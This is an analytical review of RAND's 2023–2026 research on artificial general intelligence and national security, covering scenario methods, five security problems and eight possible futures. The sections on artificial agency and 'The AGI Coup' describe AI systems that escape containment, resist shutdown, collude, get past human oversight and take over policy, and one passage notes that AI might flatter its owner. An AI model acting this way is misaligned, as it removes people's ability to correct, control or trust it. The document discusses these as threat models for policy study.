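# RAND's scenarios, exercises and strategies for the emergence of artificial general intelligence, 2023–2026

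## RAND's work on AGI: who does it and with what methods

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do any intellectual task a person can. RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization in Santa Monica, California, has advised the US military and government since the 1940s. Since 2023, some of its researchers have studied what the arrival of AGI would mean for US security. They mostly produce planning material. They describe possible futures, run crisis exercises with officials and outside experts, model the US-China race mathematically, and recommend strategies. They often disagree, so each recommendation represents only the views of the people who signed it.

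### Who does the work

Most of the papers come from two centers in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. The Technology and Security Policy Center studied technologies with both civilian and military uses, and its researchers wrote a report on eight AGI futures. In October 2025, RAND merged that center with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

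The other center began in December 2023 as the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, its founders, Mitre and Predd, explained why they work on a technology that might never come. They treat AGI as a technically credible possibility and leave the date open, because a government that dismissed the possibility would have no ideas ready if AGI arrived. Like the case for insurance, this reasoning justifies some preparation for any grave possibility that nobody can rule out, but it doesn't settle how much. By October 2025 the initiative had become the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, and RAND lists Joel Predd as its director.

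The center funds its research from RAND's operating income and from gifts. The donors listed in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) include DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). RAND states that its donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

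The main publications so far:

- **November 3, 2023.** Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, sketched four answers to the question of who might control AI.
- **February 2025.** Mitre and Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a list against which to judge any AGI strategy.
- **2025.** Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, described the eight futures. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, wrote up a workshop from June 2024.
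- **September 24, 2025.** A University of Pennsylvania institute released Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of outside papers that it had commissioned together with RAND.
- **October 2025.** Two exercise reports appeared eight days apart: Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, and then the Robot Insurgency report by Smith and colleagues.
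- **March 9, 2026.** Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argued that people can keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if relations between rival powers stay stable enough to allow it.
- **2026.** Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the race as a series of games. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, reported on an exercise about AI and biological threats.
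- **November 16, 2026.** Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, writing with three colleagues, drew together 26 games about economic and social disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026.

### The 2023 starting point

In *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel and colleagues described four scenarios that differ in who controls AI. In the first, US companies continue developing it with little regulation. In the second, fear of catastrophe leads the US government to nationalize development, perhaps with close allies, and other governments start their own programs to avoid falling behind. In the third, Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough that Western officials had not foreseen. In the fourth, a consortium of governments, companies and universities shares computing resources and tests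 systems jointly. The team presented the scenarios to technologists, policymakers and scholars, and based its findings on their criticism.

Two of those findings recur in RAND's later work. The first is that AI might become an actor in world politics as well as a tool, with objectives unlike those of any government or company. The second is that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, which the experts agreed was because the United States was better at letting private firms innovate. They thought China might still do better at using existing AI in its workplaces and weapons.

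Pavel and colleagues mainly advised governments to build resilience. They argued that regulation could not contain AI because it lacks the chokepoints that make it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons: data and computing power are widely available, and nobody can reliably predict where the next advance will come from. They recommended that governments concentrate on limiting harm, above all in biosecurity, and gain influence over companies through liability rules, public data sets and economic incentives.

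The claim that AI has no obvious inputs to control was doubtful even in 2023, since the same paper describes frontier AI as the work of companies with vast computing resources. RAND now researches compute as an instrument of AI policy. If advanced chips are a chokepoint, the case for resilience has to rest on Pavel and colleagues' narrower claim that hardware controls will not be enough in the long run.

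### What the terms mean

RAND researchers define AGI in different ways. In the 2025 report on eight futures, Pavel and colleagues use the term for powerful AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, and reserve "artificial superintelligence" for machines that far outperform people in every field. Mitre and Predd's definition requires competence only across "a wide variety of tasks", but it includes superhuman as well as human-level cognition. Smith and colleagues note that other definitions depend on how quickly a system could reach superhuman ability.

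These differences matter for planning. A system with broad skills and a few stubborn gaps meets the "wide variety" definition but not the "any task" one, so two analysts can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree on whether AGI has arrived. A definition that includes rapid improvement also assumes something about warning time, since it leaves little room for a slow transition that governments could watch and adjust to. Sytsma and co-authors' description of AGI as hypothetical in November 2026 is easier to defend on the strict definition than on the loose one.

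*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend. It differs from *loss of control*, which means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. People may still be able to switch off a misaligned system. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, the players face a loss of control without knowing whether the AI is misaligned. AI agents spread through the world's computer networks and nobody can stop them, but nobody knows what goals they have, if any.

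*First-mover advantage* is the lasting lead that a state might gain by reaching AGI before its rivals. If a rival can catch up in a few months, arriving first may be worth too little to justify the risks a government would take to get there.

A *scenario* is a description of a possible future, used to test plans. A *forecast* estimates what will happen or how probable it is. The Chinese breakthrough in the 2023 paper is a scenario rather than a forecast, since the paper describes it in detail but reports that its experts thought such a breakthrough highly unlikely. RAND also makes forecasts, through a separate initiative in the same division, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

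### Planning from assumptions

Pavel and colleagues borrowed from assumption-based planning for the eight futures. RAND developed this method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when Army planners had been extrapolating current trends to a single most likely world and planning for that. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argued that this approach works in stable periods but fails in uncertain ones, when no single future is very likely and a plan built on one can be badly wrong. Their alternative starts from the assumptions in the current plan, which planners can know.

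Dewar explains the method's five steps in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, using the example of someone planning a Friday dinner date on a restaurant patio.

1. *Find the important assumptions.* An assumption is important if the plan would have to change should it prove false. The patio plan assumes warm, dry weather.
2. *Find the vulnerable ones.* These are the assumptions that some plausible event could break before the plan is complete. Rain by Friday evening is plausible.
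3. *Define signposts.* A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption weakening or failing. Here it is a forecast, on Friday morning, of rain that evening.
4. *Define shaping actions*, which help an assumption hold. Nobody can shape the weather, but a phone call to reserve a table protects the assumption that one will be free.
5. *Define hedging actions*, which prepare for failure. If the car has been acting up, the planner can ask a neighbor today about borrowing theirs on Friday.

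A good signpost comes early enough to act on. Rain falling on the plates also proves the assumption wrong, but too late to save the evening. Dewar and colleagues added that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not be deliberately misleading. Unlike weather forecasts, signs of a rival government's progress toward AGI may fail the second condition, because the rival has reasons to hide or fake a lead.

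Assumption-based planning is also a loose fit for AGI because it was designed to improve an existing plan, and Dewar and colleagues warned that it reveals less when the plan is tentative. Pavel and colleagues had no plan to test. They wrote fictional worlds and asked what would have to be true for each to come about. Their signposts can therefore show that a given world is approaching, but officials would still have to work out which current policies no longer make sense.

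The method's inventors wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and that the practical test is whether planners find it useful. Dewar's book offers anecdotes, not measurements. In one, from late 2000, the team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The head of planning was taken aback, then agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

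### Choosing futures without probabilities

RAND's choice of scenarios draws on a wider family of its methods, called decisionmaking under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. Because a single best forecast is then a poor basis for action, analysts test policies against many different futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them, even if it is the best choice in none.

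Following this tradition, Pavel and colleagues chose the most consequential futures rather than the most probable. Even a small chance of disaster can justify action now. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. But this approach makes all eight futures look equally deserving of attention, and it doesn't help readers decide how worried to be. Pavel and colleagues do not claim that the eight cover the full range of possibilities. They also assume from the start that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so the exercise is not evidence for either assumption.

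### Working backward from a good outcome

RAND has also used backcasting, in which participants imagine themselves in a desirable future and explain how the world got there. On June 12, 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, a group that applies history to present-day decisions, brought 12 people to RAND's Washington office for a day-long exercise. Lempert and colleagues suspected that AI might change society more than people can readily imagine. They hoped that history would help participants imagine such change, by showing how different the past was, and keep their speculation realistic.

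The participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Half of them received *Rising Choir*, a scenario set in 2045 in which an AI tool gathers public opinion and lets billions of people vote directly on everything from local rules to treaties, while robots do most daily work and the economy has grown twentyfold. The others received *The Singularis*, in which people with and without AI enhancements live together amicably and work ten hours a week. Each group imagined that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how its scenario came about, and a journalist interviewed the group about the book. Over lunch the organizers presented three historical cases, on machines that displaced workers, on electricity and investment bubbles, and on the monopolies of the late 19th century. The groups then revised their stories.

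In the morning both groups spent much of their time challenging the scenarios. The *Rising Choir* group, for instance, doubted the twentyfold growth because new technology has not always raised productivity. In the afternoon the discussion widened to which 20th-century institutions might need rebuilding and why governments lack the expertise to regulate AI flexibly. Lempert and colleagues took this shift as a sign that the history had broadened participants' thinking. It may have, but every group was given the history, and any group might think more broadly on its second attempt at a problem. Most participants also had earlier ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute. The organizers recommended that future workshops be designed to measure what history adds, and that participants write their own scenarios.

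### Starting from a crisis

The workshop had deliberately set aside doomsday scenarios and existential risk from AGI. The Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, by contrast, revived an older RAND format that begins with something going wrong. *The Day After... Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force in which teams learned that someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a third country, and had to work out a policy response. RAND later applied the format to attacks on information systems, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts, and included telecommunications companies alongside national security officials.

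The Day After AGI exercises compress this into two hours. Smith and colleagues justify the choice of a crisis by arguing that AGI's effects are so large and so hard to specify in advance that Washington probably won't deal with them mainly through early legislation. Policy will more likely develop through incidents that force a response. If so, it is useful to find out beforehand what officials in a crisis meeting would want to know, which capabilities they would need but lack, and which response plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they should already have.

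The claim is plausible, though it could also become an excuse for not legislating. Because the designers decide what the AI does, the players' reactions can expose gaps in preparation but provide no evidence about how a real system would behave. The short format makes up for some of this by allowing many runs with different kinds of people. There have been hundreds so far, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

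## Five national security problems used to judge AGI strategies

In February 2025, Mitre and Predd listed five problems that any US strategy for AGI would have to deal with. AGI might give one country a decisive weapon. It might shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it. It might teach nonexperts to build dangerous weapons. It might act independently of the people who made it. The race to build it might itself lead to war.

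Mitre (2025) presented the five problems to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity on March 25, 2025, in testimony that shares the paper's title, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the US government would do if, within a few years, a leading AI lab announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Officials would face that question whether or not anyone called the model AGI. The model could be used to break into computer networks or repair them, so its effect on security would depend on who had access first and what they did with it.

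### Sudden decisive weapons

In the problem Mitre and Predd call "wonder weapons", one state reaches AGI first, quickly gains from it a military capability that nobody else has, and can defeat a rival before the rival catches up. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys so much of the enemy's arsenal that the enemy cannot meaningfully retaliate. Mitre expects such an advantage to upset the military balance in important regions, create proliferation risks and speed up the race.

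The example is weaker than the phrase suggests, because in Mitre's version the strike disables only the victim's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. A victim with missiles or nuclear submarines could still use them, unless the attack also reached the networks that command them. A weapon is decisive only if the attacker can disable every serious means of retaliation and is confident of this beforehand. The problem also disappears if rivals gain the same capability soon afterward (RAND's game models examine how long a lead would last), or if defenders use similar AI to fix the vulnerabilities first.

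*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. The main limit has been a shortage of experts, which Sulmeyer expects AI to relieve. If it does, past operations are poor evidence of what a million expert programmers could do. That still doesn't mean they could disable a whole country's defenses at once, because an attack in which everything must work on the first day takes more than extra labor.

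### Gradual shifts in power

AGI could also change the balance of power without any single breakthrough, by changing which forces and methods work best as militaries adopt it at scale. Mitre mentions the choices between precision and mass and between centralized and decentralized command, and the contest between hiders and finders. Missile submarines, for instance, protect a country's ability to retaliate because they are hard to find. If AGI could combine faint signals from many sensors well enough to track them, countries that depend on them would become less secure and countries with good sensors would gain.

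Mitre, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more in military history than achieving it first. If adoption usually matters more, a country that reaches AGI second but reorganizes its armed forces faster could gain the advantage, and being first would be worth less. A strategy can prepare for both slow adoption and a wonder weapon, but evidence that AGI's military effects will depend on slow adoption is also some evidence against a sudden decisive weapon.

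AGI would not cause a systemic shift if rival states adopted it at similar speeds and it helped hiders as much as finders, or if armed forces bought it but kept working as before.

### Nonexperts with dangerous weapons

AGI might act as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor". Much of the information needed to make dangerous weapons assumes training that amateurs lack. An AI tutor could explain each step and put it in context, enabling more people to create a threat. Mitre gives the example of virulent malware.

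Mitre adds that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. Someone who understands how to grow a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. This gap is the main reason the problem might not arise, but Mitre thinks it is narrowing, partly because AI agents can now carry out some tasks themselves. The gap is smallest for malware, Mitre's own example, because writing the code is most of the building. Physical barriers matter much more for biological weapons, and a government could limit the risk by controlling materials and laboratory services even if it could not control the information AI systems provide.

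### Artificial entities with agency

An AGI might become autonomous enough to count as an actor in world politics. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that "breaks out of the box", escaping the computers where its developers confined it, and then operates across the internet and makes consequential decisions on its own. A misaligned system could do harm that nobody intended, and at the extreme, people lose control of it. A system pursuing almost any objective has a reason to resist being turned off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

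Reliable containment or a dependable way to shut the system down after an escape would prevent this problem. Alignment alone might not, because an AGI that faithfully pursued the goals of a company or government without supervision would still be a new kind of actor. Other states would have to guess what it would do and whom to hold responsible.

### Instability during the race

The last problem arises before anyone has AGI. Governments and companies race to dominate the technology, tensions rise, and the effort to get ahead provokes a conflict instead of deterring one. Mitre compares this to the nuclear arms race. How much risk a government accepts depends partly on what it believes about AGI's feasibility and its rival's progress and intentions. If it overestimates any of these, it may build up its forces or attack first.

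A war over AGI could start if one government believed that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, even if AGI turned out to be impossible. That government might try sabotage first, but the rival might treat sabotage much like an act of war. The danger would be much smaller if each side could check the other's progress, or if both believed that whoever came second could soon catch up.

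### One policy against all five problems

Mitre told the senators that the list could serve as a rubric for the coming National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document. A rubric is more useful than a list of worries because the problems interact. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk by Mitre, reports a warning that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse.

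Mitre's own advice contains an example. In the video version of the testimony, Mitre asked the government to understand the technology, which private companies are building; to experiment with military uses, involving operators and using enough computing power; and to prepare plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. The experiments would include looking for possible routes to a wonder weapon. This search could protect the United States from surprise, but if Chinese officials learned of it, they might conclude that Washington was preparing a first strike, and the risk of instability would grow.

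The same thing would hold across all five problems for a larger policy in which the US government merged the leading American AI projects into one secret program, ended private work at the frontier and tried to reach AGI before China. The scores in this table are the author's illustration, not RAND's.

| Problem | Effect of the project | Main reason | What could change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
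| Sudden decisive weapons | Eases it, for the United States | Pooled talent and computing power make a US lead more likely, and secrecy makes theft harder | Spies need to penetrate only one program |
| Gradual shifts in power | Probably worsens it | Secrecy keeps AGI away from the companies and military units that would have to adopt it | The program releases useful systems quickly |
| Nonexperts with dangerous weapons | Eases it | Fewer people can use the most capable models | Foreign developers release comparable models |
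| Artificial entities with agency | Unclear | Domestic competitors no longer rush each other, but fewer outsiders can find mistakes | The government lets independent testers in, or cuts testing to beat China |
| Instability during the race | Worsens it | Rivals see a national effort to gain a decisive advantage, and have one obvious target | Rivals can inspect the program and trust what they find |

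The table is useful for finding out what the policy depends on, but adding up its rows would be a mistake because one large harm can outweigh two modest benefits. The policy's main benefit is a US lead in decisive weapons. If no such weapon is possible, that benefit disappears, but slower adoption and a frightened rival remain.

The policy does not clearly look better if such a weapon *is* possible, either. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then China has a strong reason to stop a US project before it succeeds. On this view, the policy would score better on decisive weapons but worse on instability. China might fail to detect the project or be unable to stop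 it, but a merger of the best-known US AI companies would be difficult to hide.

The first row also depends on which country's security the list considers. For the United States, a US wonder weapon is better than a Chinese one, but Mitre includes proliferation and a faster race among the consequences of such a weapon, and a US breakthrough could lead to these too.

The table can also help improve a policy. A project run jointly with allies and open to some inspection would probably frighten China less and catch more mistakes, but it would also give up part of the lead the project was created to secure.

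### Reasons for the United States and China to cooperate

In August 2025, RAND's Chase and Marcellino examined where the same five problems give Washington and Beijing reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. The RAND newsletter *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) summarizes their conclusions. They warn that the risk of conflict could grow if either country achieves AGI, but think AGI could also give both countries reasons to reduce risks together. Some cooperation would probably help both avoid outcomes that neither wants. Chase and Marcellino do not expect cooperation to develop by itself, and they call for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" to begin right away.

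Of the five problems, their conclusion seems strongest for nonexperts. Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that the United States and China both want to protect their infrastructure and public safety from attacks by nonstate groups using AI, and that their companies build the vast majority of the best models. Together, the two countries could therefore address much of the danger, for instance by agreeing on common safety guidelines for releasing models. Preventing chatbots from teaching amateurs to make pathogens would not require either country to give up much military power.

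An AGI that nobody could stop would also harm both countries, but cooperation on this problem is harder because each might suspect the other of using a joint slowdown to catch up. Sharing containment methods could also help a rival, since a government that can contain a powerful system can build one sooner at less risk. Both countries would also benefit from avoiding an accidental war. Crisis communications would help, though a government that is behind may prefer to keep its rival uncertain.

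Decisive weapons and gradual shifts in power offer countries much less to share, because one country's gain is largely the other's loss. A gradual shift leaves a country time to respond by changing its own forces, so sustained competition is likely. An imminent decisive weapon is more dangerous because it leaves little time to respond and creates a reason to attack.

A RAND report models the race to develop AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. It lists uncontrolled AGI, misuse by nonexperts and great-power instability among the global risks. The model suggests that incentives will keep favoring faster development until the two sides have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of those risks, meaning that each side understands the dangers and knows that the other does too. This is a good reason to hold talks early, even if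 they produce no treaty.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The think tank also distinguishes phases of AGI's emergence, from one in which neither country has it to one in which both do. Incentives probably change between phases, since a government that doesn't know who will win may accept limits on both sides that it would reject once it was clearly ahead. This supports Chase and Marcellino's case for starting now.

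### Overlaps, missing weights and gaps

The five categories overlap. Programming skill alone appears in three of them: a state uses it for a disabling cyberattack, an amateur uses it to make malware, and an AGI uses it to escape. The list mostly sorts dangers by who acts, so one technical advance can make several of the problems worse. Sorting them this way is useful for assigning responsibility within a government, where different agencies deal with foreign armies and with terrorists, but less useful for tracking AI's abilities.

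Decisive weapons and instability also overlap because the belief that such a weapon is coming is one of the main causes of instability. Mitre mentions the race under both headings. An analyst who scores the two problems separately may count the same benefit twice. For example, a policy that convinces governments that coming second is tolerable would get credit for weakening the first-mover advantage and again for calming the race.

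Mitre and Predd do not rank the problems. The testimony numbers them but gives no probabilities or weights. Two analysts could agree on every cell of the table above and still disagree about the project, because one fears a Chinese breakthrough most and the other fears losing control of AI. How RAND's authors weigh those two fears is a separate dispute. Leaving out weights was reasonable in a paper meant to start a discussion, but it means the rubric can expose a trade-off but does not help anyone decide whether to accept it.

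Mitre and Predd present the list cautiously. Mitre says only that each problem might arise, and describes the world after AGI as uncertain and hotly debated. RAND's *The Indo-Pacific* (2025), another newsletter, quotes the paper's call for a strategy that is "anticipatory and adaptive" and treats AGI as both a promise and a peril.

However, the five problems don't account for AGI's potential benefits. A worldwide halt to AGI development, if governments could enforce one, would score well on all five, even though its biggest drawback would be losing whatever good AGI might have done. A strategist would have to consider that loss separately.

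The five problems also leave out ordinary accidents. AI agents that run a power grid or a payment system could fail together without an attack, and without having escaped or resisted shutdown. A RAND perspective paper published in July 2026 treats such incidents as a possibly permanent feature of a world where AI is widespread. It proposes judging AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse, contagion between systems and wider social disruption. It also describes competition between countries as five separate races, including one to adopt AI throughout the economy.

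Economic disruption fits only partly under gradual shifts in power. That category covers a country growing richer or stronger than its rivals, but not the widespread job losses that might accompany its growth. Mass unemployment could still become a security problem if it led to unrest or left a government unable to sustain a long competition abroad.

The list also has no category for concentration of power at home. A small group that controlled AGI might no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers who can now refuse its orders. Katzke and Futerman include the undermining of liberal democracy among the three main risks of a race to superintelligence, alongside great-power war and loss of control. A sixth row for this problem would count heavily against the secret government project, because legislators, courts and voters would have trouble restraining a program they knew little about.

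## Eight futures built from who develops AGI and who gains

The five problems are separate dangers, and several could arise together. In July 2025, Pavel and colleagues instead described eight possible future worlds, sorted by how many actors develop AGI and which countries gain power from it. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues had sorted their scenarios only by who controls AI, and the later report adds how that control would affect the balance of power.

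### From drafts to a grid

The team began with a literature review, searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting". Scholars had developed little theory on the subject, so the researchers also read statements by AI companies, technologists and independent journalists. They then drafted a first set of scenarios and discussed it with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, in 26 interviews planned to last about an hour each.

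The drafts differed mainly in whether people managed to govern AGI. In the New Renaissance, they kept it under control and used it to speed up scientific discovery. In an early version of the Corked Bottle, they stopped developing it because the risks seemed too great. Governance failed in the other three drafts. In one, AGI became dominant. In another, one country or alliance took control of it. In the third, nonstate actors used it to create a "neomedieval" world of weak states and fragmented societies.

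The interview script included questions about which draft was most likely, which was most preferable and what other scenarios policymakers should consider. It also included questions about what would happen if private companies led development while Washington struggled to influence them, or if the US government took over, for example by nationalizing computing resources. Pavel and colleagues do not report how many interviewees chose each draft. A tally would have shown whether the experts found any of the drafts far-fetched, although 26 opinions would not have made a reliable forecast.

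The interviews changed the framework. Experts often named centralization, the degree to which one actor rather than many develops AGI, as important to the outcome. They also resisted the idea that the United States would simply win or lose, and expected large and mixed changes to society and world politics. The team then replaced the drafts with the final eight futures, and only the Corked Bottle kept its name. The interviews therefore tested the drafts, and the report describes no second round on the final versions. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that any blind spots among their interviewees, most of whom were AI experts, may have carried over into the report.

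The finished grid has two rows and four columns. The columns show who gains or loses power compared with the time before AGI.

| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
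| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Centralization depends partly on technology. If AGI takes enormous computing power, few can afford to develop it, but a breakthrough that lowered the cost could quickly let many others do so. Governments also have some influence, through export controls on chips, rules about who may develop AI, and decisions about whether to fund a few developers or many. This influence is one reason Pavel and colleagues chose centralization as an axis.

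### Futures with several developers

In **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads**, labs in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but American companies, universities and government agencies adopt it quickly and gain an advantage. The United States and its allies deny advanced chips and other inputs to China and Russia. Defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones, so the military balance stays fairly steady while America's technological lead grows.

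For this outcome, the United States has to keep its lead in research and talent, and AGI has to earn enough for private firms to keep investing. Developers have to make AGI reliable, and the allies have to stay united because the United States doesn't control the chip supply chain alone. A technical lead must also bring an advantage, which Pavel and colleagues say is unclear because a close follower might gain just as much. Their main analogy is the internet, which the United States developed and spread first among its allies. The internet is a good example of a country benefiting from a technology it shared, but it offers less support for the idea that the coalition would benefit by withholding one.

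**Cold War 2** begins with similar technology, but the United States and China build roughly equivalent AGI, although each tries to deny the other what it needs. The United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Both countries deploy automated ships, aircraft and cyberweapons amid disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and they trust each other too little to cooperate on safety.

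Pavel and colleagues assume here that AGI stays as expensive as advanced AI was in 2025, so only large companies and states can develop it. They compare the rivalry to the Cold War arms race. They also suggest ways to make it less dangerous, including more openness about AGI development and Track Two diplomacy, in which experts outside government hold talks that officials cannot or will not hold.

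In **The Wild Frontier**, AGI is cheap and easy to build or copy. Export controls fail, and thieves steal models or developers publish them. Corporations, criminals and political radicals all run AGI for their own purposes. Some less cautious developers build superintelligent systems with weak safeguards. Governments use up their resources responding to one disruption after another.

The story depends on low technical barriers, which let latecomers catch up, and on the difficulty of enforcing safety standards when so many people can build AGI. Pavel and colleagues compare it to cyber operations, which many states and private groups can already carry out, and to American fears in the 1960s that many countries would follow China in acquiring nuclear weapons. Those fears were mostly wrong, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today, partly because the weapons remained hard to build. Officials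 might have similar fears as AGI spreads, but the nuclear case shows that they can overestimate how far a technology will spread.

**The Corked Bottle** starts with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments agree to a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into data centers. The United States and China sign the treaty but evade it, and each watches the other for suspicious jumps in scientific progress or economic growth.

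For this to happen, the accident must come early enough for governments to act, and AGI must remain hard enough to build that a treaty can keep it away from nonstate groups. Pavel and colleagues compare the treaty to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of the 1980s. The missile treaty is an odd match for a scenario with patchy verification, because it provided for on-site inspections, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the missiles it covered. Its record suggests that rivals can verify some limits, at least on large objects that inspectors can count.

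### Futures with one leader

In **The New '90s**, AI is much better at finding security flaws in software than at fixing them. The US government decides that the technology is too dangerous to spread and takes direct control of its development, in close partnership with American companies. Rivals fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, so the US government can decide who gets access.

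Besides AI that favors attackers, this future requires a United States that depends little on other countries, successful alignment, and a government whose legitimacy survives the social disruption. The analogies are America's position after the Second World War and the Cold War, and Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution. Pavel and colleagues concede that these are weaker than their other comparisons. Britain is partly a counterexample, because it banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but the knowledge got out anyway.

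In **Authoritarian Advantage**, China leads in commercial use of AGI. It gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. At home, it replaces low-skilled workers with AI. The United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest, and its protectionist response slows growth and strains its alliances.

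The central assumption is that AGI suits authoritarian governments better than democracies. It might help authoritarian governments plan an economy, monitor dissidents and respond to disruption, while privacy laws and public consultation slow adoption in democracies. Pavel and colleagues recall the Cold War fear that Soviet central planning would outperform markets. That fear had proved unfounded by 1991, but they argue that AGI could remove the weaknesses that held central planning back.

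One of those weaknesses is that a dictator's subordinates are afraid to give bad news. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could solve this problem because it would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". That is a strong assumption, since a system trained to please its owner might flatter as much as human subordinates do. A ruler who could reliably obtain a truthful system would already have solved part of the alignment problem.

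In **The AGI Coup**, a few wealthy companies race to deploy superhuman systems, and armed forces come to rely on the systems. The AGIs coordinate to pursue their own goals and become so essential that people cannot switch them off, even after noticing that something is wrong. Eventually the AGIs set much of global policy for their own benefit.

This future rests on a chain of four assumptions:

1. **Capable AI systems acquire goals that conflict with human interests.** Researchers have found unintended goals in systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for desired results.
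2. **Human oversight and technical safeguards fail.** People often defer to automated judgments, especially when they must decide quickly or can't easily check the answer. Developers also hope to use AI systems to oversee more advanced ones, and errors could build up along the way.
3. **The systems collude.** Early experiments suggest that language models can do this, though on a much smaller scale than in the story.
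4. **Together, they can overcome governments.** Pavel and colleagues compare this to a military coup but don't try to explain how it would happen.

The later steps in the chain have less evidence behind them. Pavel and colleagues also describe a slower route in which people voluntarily give AGI authority because it runs things more efficiently. The fourth assumption would then be easier to satisfy, because the systems would have less human control to overthrow.

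**Mushroom Cloud Computing** is about a war over AGI before anyone has it. China sees the US lead growing and its own access to chips restricted, and fears falling behind permanently. It considers drastic action, perhaps threatening to take Taiwan by force. The fear alone could start a conflict, as in Mitre and Predd's problem of instability during the race.

The analogies are Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the US invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, a cyber operation against Iranian nuclear facilities. Pavel and colleagues point out that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy. They think these differences might restrain China's leaders, unless they come to see AGI as decisive for long-term power.

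### Changing one assumption

Spelling out the assumptions lets readers ask how one future could turn into another. Suppose the democratic coalition leads, and then a new method makes AGI cheap to build. China and Russia no longer need the chips the coalition withholds, so the allied lead shrinks. Small companies, criminals and extremist groups start building AGI too, and some skip safety testing. Governments face many new threats at once, as in the Wild Frontier.

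However, the last step, in which governments lose control, follows only if attackers benefit more than defenders. In the coalition scenario, widespread AGI also makes society more resilient by giving people cheap tools against cyberattacks, and cheaper AGI would make those tools cheaper. If defense keeps pace with attack, AGI would be widespread and governments would keep control, a future the grid does not include.

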